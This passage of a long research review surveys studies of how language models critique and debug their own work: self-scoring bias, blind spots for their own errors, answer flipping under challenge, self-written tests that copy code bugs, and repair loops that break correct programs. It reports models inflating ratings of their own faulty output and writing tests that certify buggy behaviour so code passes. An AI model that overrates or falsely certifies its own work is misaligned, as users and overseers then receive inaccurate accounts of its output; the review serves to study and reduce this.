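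Some of the movement is probably legitimate, and some is overconfidence. He et al. say that entrenchment causes the harm to accuracy, but their evidence is a correlation across set-ups. They changed the level of entrenchment partly through prompts, and forbidding a model to mention the opposing view could easily make its forecast worse in other ways. They found no such correlation for the conference papers, where acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of quality.

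### Self-scores that rise while quality does not

An earlier study compared models' opinions of their own work with a human's. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the true score. Models translated sentences into English, listed the errors in their translations and revised them, for ten rounds. Scores ran from −25 for a very bad translation to 0 for a perfect one. A graduate student rated 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models at the start and the end:

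| Model | Self-bias before refinement | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, so the gap grew because the models scored them higher. One original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation called the rats "non-diabetic" and said the speaker "elaborated" instead of "added". The human still scored it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

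Double counting in its simplest form can't explain this growth, because the models saw only the latest draft and feedback, not their earlier approvals. A likelier cause is the procedure, which kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. If eleven drafts were equally good and a reviewer with no favouritism scored them with random errors, the highest-scoring draft would be the one the reviewer overrated most, by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect without any revision. When LLaMA2-7B picked the best of several of its own translations, its self-bias rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

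Selection can't explain the bias present before the first revision. Some of that bias may be general leniency, but another experiment points to a preference for the familiar. GPT-4 and Gemini rated translations by a different system slightly too harshly. After each model had paraphrased those translations in its own style, it rated them too generously, even though the paraphrasing had made them worse. This supports the premise that a model critiques text with the same expectations it has when writing.

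A larger model and external feedback both reduced self-bias. Self-bias levelled off after about five rounds in the largest LLaMA2 model but kept growing in the two smaller ones. When a separate program with access to a correct translation marked the errors, the models' translations improved. The program didn't supply corrections, so the models could already fix the errors once something pointed them out.

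### Catching an error in someone else's answer

A model might miss its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, or because it doesn't use that knowledge on its own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to tell these apart by presenting one error in two ways. In one version, the user's message contains a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the researcher inserts the same wrong answer into the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is:

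1 − P(correct final answer | error in own turn) / P(correct final answer | error in user's message)

If a model recovers from 60% of the user's errors and 20% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or about 67%. Across 14 open models without long reasoning, the average was 64.5%. The errors ranged from mistakes in simple arithmetic to faulty steps in multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

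The blind spot was small in reasoning models, and sometimes negative. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. A typical example from ordinary training sets contains no words that signal a change of course, such as "wait" or "however", while a typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so most of the models had the knowledge needed to correct the error.

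The 64.5% figure is a poor estimate of how often a debugging loop misses errors. Tsui inserted mistakes that were often easy to spot and that the models might never have made. When a user's message showed models errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3–10.8%. The rest may have been too hard for them to catch, or may have looked just as plausible the second time.

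The two versions differ in conversational role as well as authorship, so Tsui attributes the effect to role rather than to authorship as such. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but when it continues its own turn, it has to interrupt itself without being asked. A debugging loop removes part of that obstacle by prompting the model for a review.

### Review in a fresh context or by another model

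*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied models that were explicitly asked to review their own patches. The models wrote patches for real software issues and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. They gave the rating either in the same conversation or in a new one, where the patch appeared in a user's message. Tests showed which patches worked.

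When models rated patches in a new conversation, they scored a working patch above a failing one in 99% of possible pairs. This fell to 92% when they rated the patch in a later turn of the conversation in which they wrote it, and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single response. The models mainly inflated their ratings of faulty patches.

The bias depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually just written the patch. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias also persisted in reasoning models, and letting them reason longer did not consistently reduce it. This looks less encouraging than Tsui's result, although a reasoning model could be good at catching its mistakes partway through and still rate its finished work too highly.

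Khullar and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate code written by GPT-5. Claude inflated its ratings of the faulty patches less than GPT-5 did, even when the prompt presented them as Claude's own earlier output. So a different model is less vulnerable to this bias. But starting a fresh conversation with the same model had already removed most of the problem, so switching models brought little further improvement.

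Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found a smaller benefit from starting fresh. Song inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score combines the share of errors the model found with the share of its reports that were real errors.

| Review | F1, all material | F1, code only |
|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 28.6% | 40.7% |
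| Original session, first review | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| New session, with the original request | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% | 31.9% |

The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review there could easily be chance. The second review seems to have added false alarms, since only 21.0% of its reports were real errors, compared with 26.2% for the first. A second look from the same position added nothing useful, which agrees with the argument about repeated opinions.

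The study is small and its records are imperfect. Song excluded one run of the single-review condition because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they might not have been the model's output. Including that run would have made the fresh review's lead significant, as an earlier version of the paper claimed. The comparison with the second review is also flawed because the two conditions used different review languages.

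Reviewing a program afresh carries a risk for counterintuitive rules that neither study tested. A reviewer that sees only the finished median function doesn't know that the specification calls for the lower value, so it may label a correct program as wrong. Including the original request did not improve results in Song's experiment, but the errors there were ordinary ones that a reader could recognise without it. A safer fresh review would keep the specification and leave out the author's reasoning and earlier verdicts.

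Using a different model to critique the answer doesn't remove this danger either. Companies train their models on much the same public text, and all nine models in *The Riddle Riddle* did worse when Fascendini and colleagues removed the trick from a riddle. If two models are biased toward averaging, they will approve the averaging function for the same reason, so their approvals won't be independent.

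### When models give up correct answers

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, found that models often change their answers under review, which would be rare if entrenchment were the only effect. After each yes-or-no answer to 3,270 factual questions, they asked the model: "Are you sure? Think and answer again." For 161 programming problems, the model instead wrote feedback on its program and then revised it, without test results.

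| Task | Model | Accuracy before | After | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% |
| Yes/no questions | GPT-3.5 | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| Yes/no questions | GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% |
| Yes/no questions | o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% |
| Programming | GPT-3.5 | 61.5% | 50.9% | 28.3% |
| Programming | GPT-4o | 79.4% | 72.6% | 21.9% |
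| Programming | o1-mini | 83.8% | 79.5% | 14.8% |

On the factual questions, GPT-4o's figures imply that it was more likely to switch wrong answers (about 29%) than right ones (11%). But it started with five times as many right answers as wrong ones, so its accuracy fell. Llama-3.1-8B switched almost regardless of whether its answer was right, changing about 67% of wrong answers and 59% of right ones. When asked the same question over ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times in 81.3% of cases, which doesn't seem like entrenchment.

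People rarely ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they like, so the question is less neutral than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues traced how strongly each layer of Llama-3-8B favoured the correct answer, and found nearly the same pattern after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." When models dropped a correct answer, the challenge tended to influence them more than the original question did. Repeating the question after the challenge cut the share of correct answers that GPT-4o overturned from 11.3% to 6.0%.

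On longer tasks, some models ruined a correct solution by trying to improve it. In a simulated household, one model had put two pillows on a sofa by carrying them one at a time. When asked to reconsider, it tried to carry both at once, which the simulation didn't allow. A programmer could lose a correct but strange-looking line of code in the same way.

### Sticking to an answer and yielding to criticism

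Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, produced both kinds of behaviour in one experiment. Gemma 3 12B answered two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. A second prompt then gave another model's answer and accuracy, and let Gemma choose again. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The second prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

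Gemma never changed its first answer when that answer was visible and it received no advice. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 39% of the time if the first answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden.

The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident Gemma should have been in its first answer, given its initial confidence and the advice. The table shows Gemma's actual confidence minus this calculated value, so a positive number means overconfidence.

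| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The +0.21 is direct evidence for the third premise. Gemma received no information except its own answer, and its confidence rose as if that answer were evidence of its own correctness. Simple copying doesn't explain this. When asked to pick the even number, an easy task, Gemma changed 74.5% of the answers when the researchers had swapped in a wrong one, but only 8.8% when they showed its real answer. The effect also disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to a different model. Gemma then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden.

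The −0.30 reflects an excessive response to criticism. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in an answer, and a model with 70% accuracy disagrees:

P(first answer right) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

When the adviser disagrees, the model should become less confident but keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, however, Gemma reacted to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly, on average, as Bayes' rule implies. A drop that large would take its confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch. Gemma tended to switch even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, unless its own confidence was above about 77%.

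Advice that agreed with Gemma's answer raised its confidence only about 10% more than it should have. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma showed no confirmation bias in the sense of giving extra weight to supporting evidence. They did find that it favoured its own choice, as did GPT-4o and o1-preview. A model in a debugging loop can therefore keep its first program even if it gives no extra weight to test results that support it.

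### Which conditions produce which

A model is most likely to become entrenched in its first answer when it can see that answer, treats it as its own, and has no hint in the prompt that it is wrong. If the prompt contains a challenge or a contrary opinion, the model is more likely to waver, especially when its confidence is low. Seeing its first answer only partly keeps a model from changing it under criticism, since Gemma still did so 39% of the time.

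The task also affects whether a model favors its first answer or wavers. The clearest cases of inflated self-approval come from models scoring finished work, and the clearest cases of wavering come from models told to answer again. A debugging loop that prompts the model with "Is this program correct?" is closer to scoring, while one that uses "Find the bug and fix it" is closer to answering again. The effect of long reasoning varies. DeepSeek R1 was less entrenched than the other models, but in the wrong answers Jang and colleagues examined from reasoning models, familiar reasoning took up a growing share of the trace.

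These tendencies don't cancel out when the correct rule is counterintuitive. A model that has written the familiar averaging function will probably be confident in it, so it is likely to approve the function in a neutral review and may keep it even when challenged. A model that has followed the specification and written the lower-median function will probably be less confident, because the result looks odd. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, models changed their answers more often when they were less confident, so the same challenge should make a model abandon the correct function more readily than the wrong one.

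That is a prediction, since none of these experiments compared familiar rules with unfamiliar ones. Researchers could test it by giving a model specifications for both kinds of median, asking "Are you sure?" after each correct program, and counting how often the model abandons it.

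## Self-generated tests that repeat the code's mistake

When a model writes the expected outputs for its own tests, running the code only compares the program with the model's own expectations. Such tests may therefore fail to correct a model that keeps approving its own answer.

### The lower median goes through the loop

Suppose the model has followed the specification and written a correct lower-median function, but thinks of the familiar average when it writes its tests. It runs four of them:

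| Input | Expected output | Actual output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| [7] | 7 | 7 | Pass |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | 2 | Fail |
| [10, 20] | 15 | 10 | Fail |

The loop sends the two failures back to the model, but they don't show whether the expected or the actual output is wrong. The model could reread the specification and correct the tests, but the usual instruction is to repair the program, and the same change would fix both failures. So the model changes the function to average the middle values. All four tests pass, the loop stops, and the user gets the familiar function instead of the specified one.

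A test run can have four outcomes, depending on whether the program is right and whether it passes:

| | Passes the model's tests | Fails the model's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right program | True positive: the loop keeps it | False negative: the loop tries to repair working code |
| Wrong program | False positive: the loop stops with the bug in place | True negative: the loop tries to repair a real bug |

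The correct function failed the tests, which is a false negative. If the model had written the averaging function instead, it would have passed the same tests, which is a false positive. The same misreading can cause either error, but only the false negative leads the model to reject a valid rule. The false positive lets it keep a wrong rule it had already adopted.

### Four models test their own programs

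*Revisit Self-Debugging* (Chen et al.) illustrates the loop with a rule much like the lower median. The task is to shift the digits of a number to the right, moving digits that fall off the end back to the front. If the shift is larger than the number of digits, the function must instead return the digits reversed. For 12345 and a shift of 6, the program correctly returns 54321, but the model's test expects 51234, the result of an ordinary shift. The model applied the reversal rule in the code but not in the test. The program does have a bug, since it also reverses the digits when the shift equals the number of digits, but the test fails for an unrelated reason.

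To measure how often such tests mislead, the researchers had four models from 2024 write ten tests per problem from the problem description. A program that passed all ten was kept as final. If a program failed, the researchers either told the model only that the program was wrong or gave it the input, the expected output and the actual output. The table shows accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, before debugging and after two rounds.

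| Model | Before | Oracle tests, details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% |

All four models did better with oracle tests and worse with tests they wrote themselves. Detailed feedback worked better than a bare verdict for all four when it came from oracle tests, but worse when it came from their own tests, likely because a wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong answer to produce.

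Based on the published percentages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 146 correct programs and 18 incorrect ones. Of these, 62 correct programs and 14 incorrect ones failed the tests it wrote, so 82% of the failures were false alarms. After one round of repairs using details of the test failures, the number of correct programs fell to 133.

The loop leaves passing programs alone, so every program it broke was among those 62. It could have repaired at most 14 wrong ones, so a net loss of 13 means it broke between 13 and 27 of the 62. Most of the 62 stayed correct, either because Claude identified the test as wrong or because it rewrote the code without changing its behaviour.

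### Why self-testing helped on harder problems

GPT-4o did benefit from its own tests on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming competition problems. One round with bare verdicts raised its accuracy from 46.0% to 49.3%, and 14 of the 15 problems it gained were of medium difficulty. The next table shows what happened to its first programs, with counts again converted from percentages.

| Problems | Right, passed | Right, failed | Wrong, passed | Wrong, failed |
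|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89 | 55 | 4 | 16 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 52 | 90 | 3 | 14 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 9 | 49 | 4 | 113 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 0 | 7 | 3 | 106 |

The label counts in *Revisit Self-Debugging* show more true negatives than false negatives on medium and hard problems, although one passage in the paper describes the reverse. When a program for a medium problem failed its self-generated tests, it really was wrong in 113 of 162 cases, compared with only 14 of 104 for easy problems.

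GPT-4o wrote worse tests for harder problems. Its tests failed 38% of the correct programs on HumanEval+, 63% on easy LiveCodeBench problems and 84% on medium ones. On the medium problems, they also failed 97% of the incorrect programs, so failing them was little evidence that a program was wrong. Programs that failed were usually wrong only because most of the programs tested were wrong.

When two-thirds of the first attempts are wrong, a second attempt has more wrong solutions to fix than correct ones to break. Asking GPT-4o to retry every medium problem without any tests might have worked about as well.

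False alarms can also occur on harder problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially solved 19 of the 116 hard problems, but all 19 correct programs failed the tests it had written. After two rounds of self-debugging with details, it had only 10 right.

Chen and colleagues point out that the benefit on difficult problems will not last if models learn to solve them. As first attempts improve, there are more correct programs to break and fewer incorrect ones to fix, so the tests must become more reliable just to avoid doing harm.

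### Wrong expected outputs come in clusters

Chen and colleagues also checked the tests against reference solutions. On HumanEval, 89.8% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were correct, but only 59.1% of its test suites had no wrong outputs. A single wrong expected output makes a correct program fail the suite, so fairly accurate tests can still produce many false negatives.

If errors fell at random, even fewer suites would have been free of them:

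P(all ten outputs right) = 0.898¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain problems. About 10% of all outputs were wrong and 41% of suites had errors, so an affected suite had about 2.5 wrong outputs out of ten on average. The other three models show the same pattern.

A misread rule would produce clusters like this. A model that thinks the median always averages the middle values will make the same mistake in every test with an even-length list. But clusters could also come from problems whose outputs are hard to work out by hand, where a model would make several unrelated slips. The accuracy figures don't show which cause is responsible.

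When a model has to decide whether to trust a failed test, an isolated error in the tests is easier to spot than a repeated one. If one test out of ten fails because of an arithmetic error, the nine passes give the model a reason to suspect the test. If every test with an even-length list fails in the way the familiar rule predicts, the failures look like independent evidence of a bug, although they all come from the same misreading of the rule.

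### Showing the model a trace instead of a verdict

Chen and colleagues removed the expected outputs from the loop. The model still supplies test inputs, but after each run it receives only the values of the program's variables before and after each block of code, and must judge from them whether the program is right. For the lower-median function and the list [4, 1, 3, 2], the trace would show the sorted list [1, 2, 3, 4], the position 1 and the returned value 2. The table gives the average accuracy across HumanEval+, LiveCodeBench and the extended version of MBPP after two rounds.

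| Model | Before | Verdict only | Details | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 71.1% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9% | 72.9% | 68.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.7% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 63.6% |

Traces gave the best result of the three methods for every model, but mainly because they lowered scores less. Two models ended slightly above their starting scores and two slightly below. On HumanEval+ alone, three models gained 0.6 points, which is one problem out of 164.

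A trace helps with an unusual rule because the model can compare each step with the specification, and the prompt contains no "2.5" to contradict the result. But the model again makes the final judgement, and if it expects an average, it can still decide that 2 is a mistake.

### Tests written after faulty code

The models in *Revisit Self-Debugging* wrote tests from the problem description. Coding assistants often write the program first, then the tests in the same conversation, with the program in view. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared the two orders with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

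For each problem, the researchers had a model write ten solutions and kept one faulty solution that failed few of the reference tests, so that the bug would be hard to find. They then had the models write tests either from the problem description in a new conversation or as the next step in a conversation that already contained the faulty program. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed.

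Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did worse with the code in view. They also made little use of the description once they could see the code. Adding the description to the code raised the detection rate by only 1.9 percentage points, and the difference was not significant for any model.

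More elaborate prompting didn't solve the problem. Konstantinou and colleagues tried having the model summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct its own tests. All three methods detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. With the self-questioning method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests but still found fewer faults.

The tests often ran the program on inputs that exposed the fault. Tests generated from the description used such inputs less often than most of the others, yet they detected more faults. This suggests that the models chose suitable inputs and then recorded the faulty output as the expected one, although the researchers did not check the expected outputs directly.

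Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found a much larger gap of this kind. They picked tests that together ran as much of the code as possible, and tried them on about 6,000 hard-to-find faults in programs written by models. The tests made roughly a third of the faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, but detected only 1–2% of the faults. A programmer could not tell from the code coverage that the tests had missed nearly all the faults.

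### Measuring both effects of buggy code

Konstantinou and colleagues counted the faults that tests found. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, also counted the tests that supported a fault. They used 318 Java methods with real bugs, along with the later corrected versions. Eleven models wrote tests from either the buggy or the corrected version, and the researchers ran each test on both. Two of the models wrote tests both with and without reasoning.

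A "misguided" test passes on the buggy version and fails on the corrected one. An "effective" test does the opposite. Zhao and colleagues also call misguided tests "false negatives", though that term can also mean a correct program that fails its tests. The table shows the average share of tests in each group, with results for two versions of the remedy they proposed.

| What the model saw when it wrote the tests | Misguided | Effective |
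|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Description derived from the buggy code, without the code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| The same, after an audit of the code for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Buggy code and the derived description | 3.80% | 3.17% |

The shares are small because most tests don't trigger the bug. Among those that do, tests written by a model that saw the buggy code were more likely to treat the buggy output as correct than to expose the bug.

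Models that wrote the most effective tests from corrected code also tended to write the most misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. A model that understands code well can work out exactly what a faulty method does and record that as the intended behaviour.

The remedy is to have the model read the code and describe what the method is meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. In the stronger version, the model must look for logical mistakes and missing checks before it writes the description. This raised the average number of methods whose bug the tests exposed from 45 to 87.

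Removing the buggy code from the prompt was essential. Adding the description made little difference if the code stayed in, and asking for an audit and writing the tests with the code still visible didn't help much either. Some descriptions also preserved the bug. Two people inspected the descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and found the bug in 48 of 318. Half of those 48 led to at least one misguided test, compared with 7% of the others.

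The remedy did not reduce false alarms about correct code. When the models worked from corrected code, 37% of their tests failed on that same code without the remedy, and 39% failed with it. About 20 percentage points of each figure seem to be tests that didn't compile, which are easy for a loop to detect as faulty. The remaining failures, roughly 16% and 19% of all tests, came from tests that ran but wrongly failed on correct code.

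The audit could make the problem worse for an unusual rule. A model that sees only the code for the lower median, without the specification, has to guess what the code is meant to do. It might decide that the programmer forgot to average the two middle values, describe the "corrected" behaviour, and write tests that the valid code will fail. Zhao and colleagues did not test unusual rules separately, so how often this happens is unknown.

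### How a fault gets into the permanent tests

Many projects keep generated tests as regression tests, which record what the software does now so that programmers notice if a later change breaks it. Tools that generate these tests generally keep a test only if the current code passes it. If the code is wrong, the tools discard the tests that would have revealed the fault.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured the consequences in the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They inserted small faults that the existing tests had missed into 145 past changes to the libraries. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, revising it up to six times until it passed and covered the changed lines. A normal tool would discard tests that never passed, but the researchers kept them to count the faults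 they revealed.

| Library | Tests that support the fault | Tests that reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% |

The procedure explains part of this difference, because the model had to keep rewriting any test that the faulty code failed. In the lower-median example, the test stayed fixed and the model rewrote the code instead. When code and test conflict, each loop always changes the same one, without checking which matches the specification.

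In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check, so calling a function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. Functions normally work with their default settings, so a preference for familiar behaviour can hardly explain this. The model apparently deferred to the code even though the code behaved oddly.

The same deference could protect an unusual rule that the code implements correctly. A model that sees a correct lower-median function may write a test expecting 2 because the function returns 2. Such a test provides no evidence that the rule is valid, but it won't make the loop discard the rule.

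Charoosaei and colleagues took each fault that had gained a supporting test and carried both through the later changes to the library. At the end, 83–91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code. Most of the other faults had disappeared because someone had rewritten the lines that contained them. Because the researchers reinserted the fault after every change, these figures show that ordinary development seldom disturbs a fault and its test. They don't measure how long programmers would take to find a real bug.

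A test that repeats the code's mistake does harm when someone corrects the mistake. Suppose a model wrote the averaging function and then a test expecting 2.5. The wrong function passes this test for months. When a programmer corrects the function to return the lower median, the test fails even though the code is now right, and a model told to make all the tests pass may bring the averaging back.

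### What writing the tests first can fix

Programmers have long recommended writing tests before code, partly because a test written first cannot copy the program's mistakes. The results of Konstantinou and colleagues support this advice for language models, provided that the model writes the tests in a separate conversation. On MBPP, even tests written from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions detected more faults than tests written with the code in view.

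But the independent tests also missed three-quarters of the faults. Hamidi and colleagues tried a related remedy, in which the model kept the test inputs and worked out new expected outputs from the task description, without seeing the code. Detection improved by only about 6.6% on average. Hiding the code stops the model from copying the code's wrong outputs, but the model still has to work out the correct ones itself.

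Konstantinou and colleagues studied only wrong programs, so their experiment could show that tests written first catch more bugs, but not how many correct programs those tests would reject. The best evidence on that comes from *Revisit Self-Debugging*, where the models wrote their tests from the description, and those tests still rejected between 38% and 56% of the models' own correct programs on HumanEval+.

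Writing the tests first therefore protects against mistakes that begin in the code. It cannot correct a misreading of the specification, because the model can bring the same misreading to both the tests and the code. A model that takes "the lower of the two middle values" to mean their average will expect 2.5 whether it writes the test before or after the function. Writing the tests first might even hurt a model that happened to get the function right, since it would no longer have the correct code to copy from.

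A worked example from the user can expose a mistake that the model's code and tests share. If the specification gives 2 as the median of [1, 2, 3, 4], the loop has one expected output that did not come from the model, and a function that averages the two middle values will return 2.5 and fail. As with any oracle test, the specified rule and the model's mistaken rule must give different outputs for the example.

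## Bug-fixing loops that damage correct code

A model can break correct code to satisfy a wrong test, but it can also do so when no test has failed, just because a prompt tells it to look for bugs. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measures how often this happens when a model repeatedly searches the same program for bugs.

The experiment used 20 programming-competition problems and, for each, 40 C++ programs submitted by people, some correct and some not. A program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test. In each round, the model received only the current code, without test results, earlier versions or a description of the problem. It looked for bugs and returned a new version, which became the input for the next round. A run could last up to 100 rounds. Both models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are small and no longer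 current.

The researchers compared two repair methods. With single edits, the model named the most important bug, if any, and replaced one passage of code. With whole-file repair, it wrote out the entire corrected program. The repair rate is the probability that one round makes incorrect code correct, and the damage rate is the probability that it makes correct code incorrect. The table gives both rates under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token and so always makes the same edit to the same program.

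| Model and method | Repair, correct start | Damage, correct start | Repair, incorrect start | Damage, incorrect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single edits | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, single edits | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

The rates cover every round of a run, so a run that starts with correct code can include repairs if the model breaks the code first. Damage exceeded repair in every case except when Gemini rewrote whole files that started out incorrect.

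With some randomness in the models' choices, damage exceeded repair in all eight comparisons, but both rates were lower than in the greedy runs. The lower rates don't show that randomness makes the loop safer, because greedy runs stopped as soon as a version recurred, while random runs could continue for 100 rounds, many of them probably after the program had settled.

The low repair rates are unsurprising, since a model can hardly find a program's errors without knowing what the program is for. The damage rates are more informative, because the model could have left the code alone.

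### Where the loop ends up

Let a be the repair rate, b the damage rate, and pₜ the share of programs that are correct after round t. If the rates stay constant:

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − b)pₜ + a(1 − pₜ)

The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at:

p = a/(a + b)

At the rates for Gemini's single edits from correct starts, the share of correct programs would eventually settle at 0.062/(0.062 + 0.293), or about 17%. If every program were correct at first, 71% would be correct after one round, 52% after two and 27% after five.

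This is only an illustration, because the formula assumes the same damage and repair rates for every program. Suppose the model never changes half of the programs, and has a damage rate of 60% and a repair rate of 10% on the rest. The first half stays correct and the share of correct programs in the other half approaches 14%, so 57% of all programs are correct in the long run. The formula would give only 25%, using the average first-round damage rate of 30% and the 10% repair rate.

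Under greedy decoding, the model breaks a given program either every time or never, so 29.3% isn't the chance that a particular program will break. The simple formula also doesn't fit the published rates. It predicts the same limit from any starting point, but Gemini's rates from incorrect starts imply a limit of 8% instead of 17%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit separately for each question, which avoids averaging over different cases.

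### Changes made and undone

In many runs under greedy decoding, the model made a change, later reversed it, and would have repeated this cycle forever. Single edits led to far more of these cycles than whole-file repair did, and the cycles were longer.

In one case, Gemini changed the formula for the length of a piece of text from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back in the next round. Each time, its explanation supported the formula it was removing.

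Some bug-fixing loops alternate between a correct program and an incorrect one. If such a loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, whether the user gets the correct program depends on whether that number is odd or even.

Some outputs filled up with repeated comments until they were useless. That damage came from a malfunction, not from misjudging the code or rejecting a rule.

### Does the model recognise only one correct version?

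Wang-Lin and colleagues conjecture that a model often encodes only one of the many correct ways to write a program. It produces that version when it can rewrite the whole file. If it can make only one edit, it has to work with someone else's version, and may treat correct parts as bugs because they don't match its own. This would explain why a model rejects valid but unusual code.

Whole-file repair had fewer cycles, which fits the conjecture. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on programs with deliberately inserted bugs, adds a little support. When a model first rewrote the correct solutions in its own words, about 76% of models' later edits were necessary, compared with 73% for the original solutions. But the share of programs that passed their tests hardly changed, so familiar code was at most slightly easier to debug.

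The cycles are evidence against the simplest form of the conjecture, because a model with one fixed idea of the correct program should move towards it and stop rather than switch between two formulas.

Another possible explanation is that asking a model to find bugs makes it report them. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix any faults in addition to giving a verdict. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found a smaller effect. Part of the original problem came from the benchmark, in which many programs labelled correct had real defects. With the labels corrected, Farrag found a false rejection rate of 3.7% when models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

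The wording of a request does matter, but an effect of that size would not explain damage rates of 29% or 42%. In the single-edit prompt, the task was to find bugs, but the model was also told that the program "may or may not contain bugs" and could answer "None".

The missing problem description may matter more, because Gemini and Qwen had to infer what each program was supposed to do. Farrag's reviewers could compare each program with its requirement.

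An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the model several correct programs for each problem, matched for length and difficulty but varying in how closely they resemble its own solution. The model would review each program with and without the problem description, and under both a bug-hunting prompt and a neutral one. If the conjecture is right, the model should do more damage to programs that are less like its own solution, even with the description and the neutral prompt. If the bug-hunting prompt causes the damage, the neutral prompt should remove most of it. If the missing description causes the damage, adding the description should remove most of it. The existing runs could provide a first check, since the conjecture implies that different correct submissions to one problem should end up as nearly the same program.

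### An internal direction for "buggy code"

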